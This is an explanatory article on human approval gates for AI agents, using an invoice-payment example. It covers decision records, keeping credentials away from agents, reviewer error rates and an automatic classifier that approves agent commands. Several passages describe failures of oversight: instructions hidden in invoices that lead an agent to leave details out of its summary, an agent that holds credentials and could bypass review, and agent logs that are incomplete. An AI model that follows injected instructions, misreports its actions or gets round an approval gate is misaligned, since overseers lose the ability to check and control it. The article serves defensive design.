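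Workflow code can easily lose a late answer. In Phillip's sample program, when the first approver misses the deadline, the workflow emails a backup approver, clears any stored decision, and starts waiting again. If the first approver answers while that email is going out, the program erases the answer. If the backup approver then doesn't respond, the workflow can reject a document that the first approver had approved. Checking for a stored answer before starting the second wait would prevent this.

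## What to record at a gate

A decision record is the stored account of a decision made at a gate. The simplest kind is a timestamped log entry such as "Alice approved".

Suppose that a month after the run, the supplier whose invoice had the missed credit asks about a difference of €200. The log entry shows only that Alice approved something on the morning of the run. The company can't tell whether she approved €2,040 or €1,840, whether she had the original invoice in front of her, which payment rules applied that day, or whether the bank transferred the amount she approved.

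*Guarded Commits*, by Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, makes the same objection and adds that a program about to send a payment can't check an entry like "Alice approved" against that payment, because the entry doesn't identify what she approved.

### One complete record

The table below shows a full record for that invoice and the question each field can be used to answer later. The names, numbers and hashes are made up.

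| Field | Entry for this invoice | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run of 3 December 2026, invoice 117 of 200, release step | Which run produced this payment? |
| Proposed action | Pay €2,040.00 to Brandt Paper, account ending 4471, for invoice 20318 | What exactly did the agent ask to do? |
| Evidence snapshot | The original invoice, purchase order 8812 and the draft payment, in version 12 of the review screen | What could the reviewer see? |
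| Artifact hash | 9f3c… | Is this the same draft that the reviewer saw? |
| Model, prompt and tool versions | Extraction model of 4 November, prompt 14, PDF reader 3.2 | Did a change to the agent cause the error? |
| Policy version | Payment rules 7: every payment needs one approval from accounts payable | Which rules applied at the time? |
| Path taken | Fetch, extract, match, draft, release gate | Did the payment go through the right gate? |
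| Automatic checks | Amount matches order: passed. Duplicate invoice: passed. Credit lines: not run | What had software already checked? |
| Reviewer and authority | Alice Moreau, accounts payable, may approve up to €10,000 | Was this person allowed to decide? |
| Times | Notified 02:41:00, opened 09:12:05, decided 09:14:10 | How long did the request wait, and how long did the review take? |
| Decision and reason | Approved with an edit: "€200 credit below the goods not deducted" | What did the reviewer decide, and why? |
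| Edit | Amount changed from €2,040.00 to €1,840.00; change 51ab…, new draft c07e… | What did the agent get wrong? |
| Observed effect | At 11:30 the bank listed one transfer of €1,840.00 to the account ending 4471 | Did the approved payment happen, and only once? |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so the company can compare hashes to check whether two drafts are identical. The artifact is whatever the reviewer approves, in this case the draft payment.

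The evidence snapshot has to be a fixed copy. A link to the purchase order isn't enough, because someone may change the order next week. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends storing the full context before notifying the reviewer. The snapshot can't include evidence the reviewer gathers elsewhere, so if Alice phoned the supplier, the only record of the call will be what she writes in the reason field.

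The record also needs a copy of the policy as it stood at the time of the decision. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, copies its references to the policy and the action from the entry made at that time and never recomputes them from the current policy file. If the company lowers Alice's limit to €1,000 in January, her December approval would seem improper to anyone who checked it against the current rules.

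Her limit matters because an approval from someone without authority is worthless. *Provable Authority* (2026) requires the approver to have their own authority over the transaction and states that approval "cannot cure a lack of authority". A user name alone doesn't show whether she had that authority at the time, since people change jobs and the company may delete old accounts.

The entry "not run" for credit lines is easy to leave out, but without it a later reader might assume the check passed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also advises against using the label "verified" on its own. A record should identify what did the checking, what evidence it used and how independent it was of the agent.

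Rejections need records as well. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes rejections in its list of events that a company must capture. Its minimal record has about ten fields, including the actor, the policy version, the time and an artifact hash. These fields establish who approved which file, but the record has no reason or observed effect to help explain why the agent keeps getting totals wrong.

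### Why the agent's summary is not enough

An agent's one-sentence summary of its proposal takes less space to store than the invoice and the exact payment, but it is a poor substitute for them. If the agent writes "Paying Brandt Paper for invoice 20318, which matches the order" after overlooking the credit, the summary repeats the mistake and contains nothing that would expose it.

An agent may also leave things out of its summary on purpose, for instance if an attacker has hidden instructions in an invoice. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description, but 98% when they read a card generated from the actual tool call. Human reviewers may perform differently, but they also can't spot a wrong account number if the description omits it. For remote payments, European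 rules already require the payer's authentication code to be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code.

The agent shouldn't write the decision record, because its log may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the agent's log lists three emails but a separate gateway recorded four. If the agent's interface records approvals, an entry shows only that the interface attributed a click to someone's account. In the invoice workflow, the review screen should record the decision, and the component that contacts the bank should record the payment.

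If the reviewer saw the agent's explanation, the snapshot should include it, labelled as the agent's. The explanation may help show why the reviewer agreed.

### Saving the record before the payment

The workflow should save everything except the observed effect before it makes a payment, then add the effect as a second entry. If it paid first and crashed before saving, there would be no record of who approved the payment.

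Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this order on a service that automatically allows or denies agents' tool calls. The service saved each decision in a database before answering, and gave no decision if it couldn't save one. Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault, including crashing, freezing or slowing parts of the system and filling its storage. Clients received 125,112 decisions, and every one was in the records.

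Shaw then set the database to confirm each save slightly before writing it to disk. Over five runs with a crash, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run.

The usual protection against tampering didn't reveal the loss. The records formed a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. But the missing entries were the newest, and a chain without its last entries is still intact. To find such gaps, the company would have to compare its records with an outside source, such as the bank's list of payments.

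Records can also exist for actions that never happened. In the runs with faults, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client. Deng and colleagues found another example in CrewAI's unfinished approvals. The observed effect therefore has to come from the bank, not from an "Approved" or "Paid" entry in the company's own system.

Saving a record took Shaw's service about 13 milliseconds on a laptop. For 200 invoices that would be less than three seconds a night.

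### Checking the record before paying

In the design that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, the decision record also controls the action. The component that carries out the action, called a commit adapter, first looks up the record and refuses to act unless four conditions hold:

1. The run passed through a gate of the required type on its way to the action. The list of steps comes from the software that runs the workflow, never from the language model.
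2. The decision used the same policy version, and the same set of earlier records, that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
3. The artifact that the adapter is about to use has the hash in the record.
4. If the decision reuses an earlier approval or comes from an automatic rule, it meets the extra requirements for that.

For Alice's decision, the adapter would confirm that the payment came through the release gate, that she decided under payment rules 7, and that the payment is the edited draft with hash c07e…. The fourth condition wouldn't apply, because she made a fresh decision.

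The second condition keeps the rules from changing halfway through a transaction. But if the company discovered a fraud and tightened its rules overnight, payments already waiting at the gate could still go out under the old rules unless the company cancelled and restarted them.

All of this establishes that the payment had a valid approval but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues make clear, not that the reviewer was right.

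#### Keeping the credential from the agent

When people merged code on GitHub without agents, the person who approved a change usually held the login needed to merge it. With an agent, a person may review the change while the agent holds the login, so the agent can merge without waiting for the review.

An invoice agent that holds the bank credentials could likewise bypass all four conditions. *Guarded Commits* suggests three ways to keep the credential away from the agent:

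- The system issues a short-lived token that works for one action on one artifact, and only the adapter receives it.
- The network blocks the agent from reaching the bank, so that requests have to go through the adapter.
- The agent runs in a sandbox without access to the credential and can only ask the adapter to act.

The design depends on this separation, which Bindschaedler and colleagues assume but don't test. They note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could use them to bypass the adapter.

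#### Three hashes for an edit

When a reviewer edits a draft, the record contains separate hashes of the draft before the edit, the change and the edited draft. The system saves the record only after confirming that applying the change to the earlier draft produces the edited one. The adapter will then use only the edited draft.

If another step replaced the bank account after Alice's edit, the hash would no longer match and the adapter would block the payment.

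The last hash alone would be enough for that. The other two, together with the stored drafts, let someone confirm later that Alice changed only the amount. They also preserve the agent's original answer, so the company can count this invoice as an error. The drafts are needed because nobody can reconstruct a draft from its hash.

### Replaying 271,035 decisions

To try out their record format, Bindschaedler and colleagues converted three public collections of past decisions into it: 33,056 code changes written by agents and reviewed on GitHub, 236,532 machine translations that people edited before publishing through Wikimedia's translation tool, and 1,447 writing suggestions that people accepted, edited or rejected.

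They describe four ways to replay a record. For the invoice workflow, these would be:

- **Playback** displays the stored invoice, order and draft without running anything.
- **Tool-stub** runs the workflow's steps again but supplies the stored results of calls to outside systems.
- **Retrieval-stub** also looks up source material afresh, such as the current purchase order, but keeps the other stored results.
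- **Live re-run** repeats everything with real systems. The company would have to disconnect the bank first.

A tool-stub replay of the original night's input could show whether a new prompt would have found the missed credit. But one successful run wouldn't prove much, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested playback, the content had the expected hash in all 252,386 cases where the collections included the finished artifact. The other 18,649 or so cases, all translations, had no stored result to check.

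This perfect score shows only that the system can store a file and get the same file back. The test didn't establish that a review screen would display the evidence correctly, and it didn't include live re-runs. None of the reconstructed records had controlled a real action. The collections contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the study tested the authority check with artificial credentials. The study also didn't compare the design with an approval system already in use, such as GitHub's protected branches, so it's unclear how much the extra records would help a company that has one.

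### Reusing an earlier approval

If a reviewer has already approved an identical case, the system could reuse that decision instead of requesting another review. *Guarded Commits* allows this only if the policy version is the same, the new case matches the old one, and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still valid and sufficient for the current gate. The system then writes a new record for the new case, with a pointer to the original decision.

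The experiment replayed past decisions in order, reused an earlier decision whenever a case matched, and compared the result with the person's actual decision. Because the data had no real credentials, the figures measure how often cases recurred, and some matches might fail the third condition in practice.

| Type of decision | Reviews avoided | Share of those where the person had decided differently |
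|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | About 4% |
| Translations | 16.8% | About 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

The rows probably differ so much in part because the definition of a match varied. Two code changes matched only if the changes and their test results were the same. Two translations matched if they had the same source text and languages, even if the machine had produced different drafts. Two writing suggestions matched if the preceding text and the prompt template were the same, so the experiment could apply a person's decision about one suggestion to a different one. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that reusing a decision is safe only if the match covers everything relevant to it, or if another check covers the rest.

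Reusing earlier decisions is a bad idea for supplier payments. A new invoice for the usual amount from the usual supplier can still contain an unusual credit. If a request matches an earlier one in every detail, including the invoice number, it is probably a duplicate that nobody should pay. Reuse works better for decisions such as which cost category a supplier's printer paper belongs in.

### Tracing a bad rule

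The experiment also tested rules that skip a review even when no earlier decision matches. The rule for translations skipped review of short passages from subject areas considered low-risk if they passed checks on terminology and structure.

Reusing earlier decisions had avoided 16.79% of translation reviews, with disagreement in 5.35% of all cases. Adding the rule avoided another 8.21 percentage points of reviews and added 5.20 points of disagreement. In numbers of translations:

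- 8.21% of 236,532 is about 19,400 extra reviews avoided.
- 5.20% of 236,532 is about 12,300 extra disagreements.
- 12,300 / 19,400 ≈ 63%, so the person had decided differently in nearly two thirds of the cases that the rule added.

Disagreement had doubled, and Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace the increase to one rule because each record showed whether a decision came from a person, an earlier approval or a rule. An overall figure would have shown only the increase.

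They then searched all 25,004 disagreements among avoided reviews, including those from reuse, for signs of what people changed. The search classified 3,444 of them. People had smoothed awkward wording in 1,768, moved phrases in 1,531 and corrected specialist terms in 145. The rule's checks covered none of these. The other 86% remained unclassified, and nobody checked the labels by hand, so the counts only give examples of the changes. Some of the disagreements may not have been errors, since translators also rewrite correct sentences to improve the style.

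Tracing the disagreement was possible because people had reviewed every translation. In a live system, a skipped review leaves no human decision to compare with. The record would still show which rule skipped the review, but the company would learn that the rule was bad only if people kept reviewing a random sample of the cases it skipped.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves out

Many companies already collect traces of their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a call to a model. Its naming conventions for the fields that describe AI operations let different tools read the same traces.

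OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the model and the conversation. A later version of the page also lists the agent's name, ID and version, and an operation for running a whole workflow. For tool calls, the *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for the tool's name, call ID, arguments and result. Together these could fill in several fields of the invoice record, including the run, the proposed action and some of the versions.

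TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions have no field for a person's approval and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. It argues that this is because the conventions serve developers looking for bugs, while an auditor wants to know who permitted the action.

A company can add its own fields, but other tools won't be able to interpret them, and the official names may change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release.

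Two common settings also make traces unsuitable as the only record. Tool arguments and results aren't recorded by default, so a standard trace might show that the agent called the payment tool but not the amount it paid. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but would lose most approvals. It's safer to keep decision records in a separate store and include the trace ID in each one.

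### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers isn't on that list, so the Act probably doesn't require logs or human oversight for the invoice workflow, though it probably would for a workflow that ranked job applicants.

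Three articles of the Act are relevant to a gate's records:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out. The fuller text in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) adds that the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
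- **Article 19**, in the copy published by DATUREX (2024), sets a minimum of six months for keeping the logs, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

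Article 12 sets purposes for the logs but leaves most details open. A record of the reviewer's authority would help an organisation show that it had met part of Article 26, but the record couldn't show that the reviewer had enough training or time.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

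### The costs of keeping records

Storage is the smallest cost for a workflow of this size. If each snapshot takes one megabyte, 200 invoices a night add up to 73 gigabytes a year. An agent that reads thousands of long documents or records video of a screen would need far more. Hashes can save space by letting many records refer to one stored copy of the same file.

Invoices from sole traders contain personal data, such as names, home addresses and bank details, which a company may have to delete after a certain time. Deleting an entry from a hash chain would break the chain, so it's better to store the documents separately and put only their hashes in the chain. After deleting an invoice, the company can still show that Alice approved a file with that hash, but no longer what the file contained. A hash of something short, such as an account number, needs a random value mixed in, or someone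 could recover the number by trying every possibility.

OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that production systems with large volumes of traces or sensitive data store the content externally and keep references to it in the trace. The content and the trace can then have separate access rules, so a developer investigating slow runs, for example, can read the trace without seeing suppliers' bank details.

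Logs can also leak secrets. If the agent passes a password to a tool as an argument, a complete record of the call exposes the password to anyone who can read the log. Removing the password afterwards changes the file, so the hash no longer matches. Keeping the bank credential in the commit adapter avoids both problems, because the agent's proposal never contains it.

Finally, the records describe the reviewers as well as the agent. The opening and decision times show that Alice decided on this invoice two minutes and five seconds after opening it. A month of records would show how fast she works, when she takes breaks and how often she disagrees with the agent. AWS recommends looking for patterns that suggest reviewer fatigue and adjusting which actions need approval. But if a manager uses the same figures to rank reviewers by speed, the reviewers have a reason to approve without reading.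 The times are also easy to misread, since an invoice may be open while Alice answers the phone.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests that access and retention should depend on what each role needs. On that principle, the team that runs the workflow could see average review times without names, and someone investigating a particular payment could see who approved it. The company could delete the exact times when reviewers opened requests after a few weeks and keep the decisions for as long as its accounting rules require.

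## How well people catch errors at gates

The times in a decision record show that Alice had the invoice open for two minutes, but not how likely she was to notice the missed credit. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers catch half of all errors. In experiments, detection rates have ranged from about 5% to more than 90%. They seem to depend heavily on what reviewers see and how rarely they encounter errors.

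### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which they approved or refused an agent's commands at permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

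The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

Using the classifier and the testers together would have raised the classifier's catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, since 137 commands were caught by both checks and 110 by neither. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if the two checks' misses had been independent, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

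The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If invoice reviewers tired at the same rate, they would review three quarters of a 200-invoice batch after their detection had dropped. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

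Another reason for caution is that Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default on several of its plans. The testers also worked in a prepared environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and developers might read more carefully when their own projects are at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

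People did much better in a smaller experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed the decisions of 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

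Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, whereas a shell command can be hard to read. The session had only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused. Yan's detection rate also partly reflects preference, because 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Without that action, the detection rate would be 68%.

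Yan's results don't suggest that fewer prompts make people more careful. In a second group, a model automatically approved eight of the requested actions, which left ten prompts, seven of them for actions that went too far. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that answered all 18 prompts. A session this short may not tire anyone, so removing prompts could still help in a longer one.

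### What an approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click without reading. That may well be true, but careful users would also approve most prompts if few needed rejecting. At the invoice gate, where 2 of 200 payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, one who caught half of the errors would approve 99.5%, and one who read nothing would approve 100%. To tell these reviewers apart, the company needs to know how many payments were wrong, for example by planting errors itself.

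A high approval rate may also reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust in the agent, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions.

Users' permission settings are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists automatic approval as a factor in 80 of 290 incident reports.

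When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They are willing to refuse an agent when they have something to judge, so the 97% approval rate for single commands doesn't come from people who accept whatever they see. The 39% isn't a detection rate, because users may also reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach or have just thought of an extra requirement, and changing a plan takes little work before the agent has started. People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, but these rates don't measure whether they find more of the errors in plans.

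### Watching instead of approving

Users seem to move away from approving each action as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, stopping it in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate was nearly double that of new users, but they still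 let the agent finish about 91% of turns.

An interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught an error. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Anthropic notes that experienced users may have taken on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users approved each action partly because that was the default setting. The study didn't measure how many errors either group missed.

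Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. The invoice workflow runs at two in the morning, when nobody is there to interrupt it. An agent can stop itself to ask for clarification, and Claude Code does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent has no reason to ask about something it has overlooked, as happened with the credit.

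### Why a reasonable process misleads

A reviewer who arrives in the morning has to judge finished work, often from a trace of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In one task from the first study, participants used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

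The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. Each display was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

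People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a list of steps looks much the same whether or not the agent made a mistake in one of them. For the invoice with the missed credit, the trace would show that the agent opened the PDF, read the amount due, found the purchase order, compared the two figures and drafted a payment. An agent that had deducted the credit would have taken the same steps, so checking whether the steps make sense would not reveal the error.

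#### Faster, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement led to the relevant screenshot or text. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong.

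| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the percentages and averages the study reports. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, and the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. With only 12 people, the differences are uncertain. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the difference in participants' confidence only just excludes it.

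Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had added the marks by hand, giving a requirement a green mark whenever the agent reported meeting it. An automatic version would have the same weakness if it relied on the agent's assessment of its own work.

#### Confidence and time

High confidence after a miss occurs with more than one kind of display. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers at a gate how sure they are would therefore be of little help in deciding which approvals to recheck.

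The time participants spent on a task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests choosing invoice reviewers who know the suppliers and accounts over those who are used to working with agents.

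A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an alert about one invoice won't keep a reviewer vigilant for the rest of the batch.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Reviewers at an invoice gate see the agent's answer before they form their own. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, shows that this can substantially affect their judgment.

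Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the set-up. Each of 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions made the radiologists' own ratings much less accurate, even among the most experienced:

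| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A missed credit is closer to a case where the AI overlooks something. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a study of such cases in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found dropped from 71% to 39%, and the readers spent less time looking.

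The percentages don't transfer to invoices, because judging a mammogram takes expertise and leaves room for disagreement. An accounts clerk can check whether a €200 credit is on an invoice by looking at the right line. But the drop in looking time is still a concern, because a reviewer who sees a draft for €2,040 and a matching order may never look for that line. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. It also finds that explanations don't consistently help, and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

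### When errors are rare

At the invoice gate, 99% of payments are correct, which makes the wrong ones easier to miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People might miss rare targets because they see less well or because they become less willing to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If *H* is the share of errors that someone reports and *F* is the share of correct items that they wrongly report, then

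*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person can tell errors from correct items. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they want before they report one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

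To illustrate such a shift at the invoice gate, suppose a reviewer catches 93% of errors and wrongly flags 14% of correct invoices. With the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, the reviewer would catch 70% and wrongly flag about 2%. In a nightly batch of 198 correct and two wrong invoices, the stricter criterion would avoid about 24 false alarms but miss about one more error every two nights.

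This loses the company more money than it saves, though it may feel like an improvement to the reviewer. If clearing each false alarm takes another two minutes, the company saves about €47 a night. If a missed error costs €1,600 on average, as in the earlier example, it loses about €740 a night. The company should therefore tell reviewers that it doesn't mind false alarms, and shouldn't count them against anyone.

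#### How far this applies to invoices

Some obvious objections to applying this research are weak. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, not just untrained volunteers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The effect also occurs when the signal stays in view long enough for people to react. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older studies of vigilance used brief signals, but that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, and the same is true of an invoice.

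Other differences between these experiments and review gates matter more. People in the experiments know what the target looks like, while a reviewer may face an error nobody has seen before, which is probably harder to catch. Comparing two amounts side by side is probably easier than searching a cluttered image. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. An invoice reviewer seldom learns that an approval was wrong, so the shift may be smaller. It seems safe to expect people to miss more errors when errors are rare, but not to assume a miss rate of 30%.

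The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Adding a delay before the "approve" button, or having two reviewers look at the same screen together, may therefore not help. The experiment with two people had them work as a pair, so two people who check an invoice separately might still do better than one.

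### What to show a reviewer

The best-tested aid is a second opinion on the particular case. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy score that averaged ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

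The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, and it measured the quality of reasoning instead of the number of errors caught. An important difference from the green check marks is that the rating came from models that hadn't written the recommendation. For invoices, the equivalent would be a warning from a detector that reads the original document separately. A green light on a wrong payment could still make a reviewer less careful.

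Other advice has less support:

| What to show | On the invoice with the missed credit | Evidence that it helps people |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "The payment equals the amount due after credits", with a link to that part of the invoice | Tested with 12 people: possibly faster, but no more errors caught |
| Assumptions | "The goods total is the amount due" | Tested only as part of the same display |
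| Source values beside results | The goods total and the credit line next to the draft of €2,040 | Plausible, but not tested separately in these studies |
| What nobody checked or found | "Credit lines: not checked" | Participants asked for it; tested only as part of the same display |
| The effect of approving | "€2,040 leaves the account today and may not be recoverable" | Incident reports and proposals |

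*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 incident reports in which uninformative approval prompts played a part. For instance, approving the short command "python3 setup.py" allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

The effect may depend on more than one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer the combined consequence of an agent's steps, the user's original intent, the exact action, and claims the reviewer can check. If Alice may approve up to €10,000, two payments of €6,000 for the same order would each look acceptable, so the screen should show the €12,000 total.

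Source values are probably the most important item on the list for catching silent errors, even without a separate test. An agent that overlooked the credit will leave it out of the assumptions and mark every requirement as met. Ordinary software can display the original invoice without relying on the agent's reading, and it should show the whole totals section. If the agent chooses which lines to highlight, it will highlight the €2,040 and leave out the credit.

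The order of information on the review screen may matter too. The screen could show Alice the original invoice first and reveal the draft only after she types in the amount due. She would have to read the totals herself, and if she entered €1,840, the software could point out that the draft shows a different amount. This would take longer than clicking "approve", and the company should test it with seeded errors before relying on it.

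## Letting an automatic classifier approve routine actions

A better review screen may help with each decision, but a company can reduce the number of decisions by having a second AI model approve an agent's routine actions, leaving only a few for people. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and now makes it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

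### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. **Actions allowed by rule.** Reading and searching files changes nothing, so these actions run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run any program, because otherwise the most damaging commands would never reach the classifier.
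2. **File edits inside the project.** Most of these also run without a check, since the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier.

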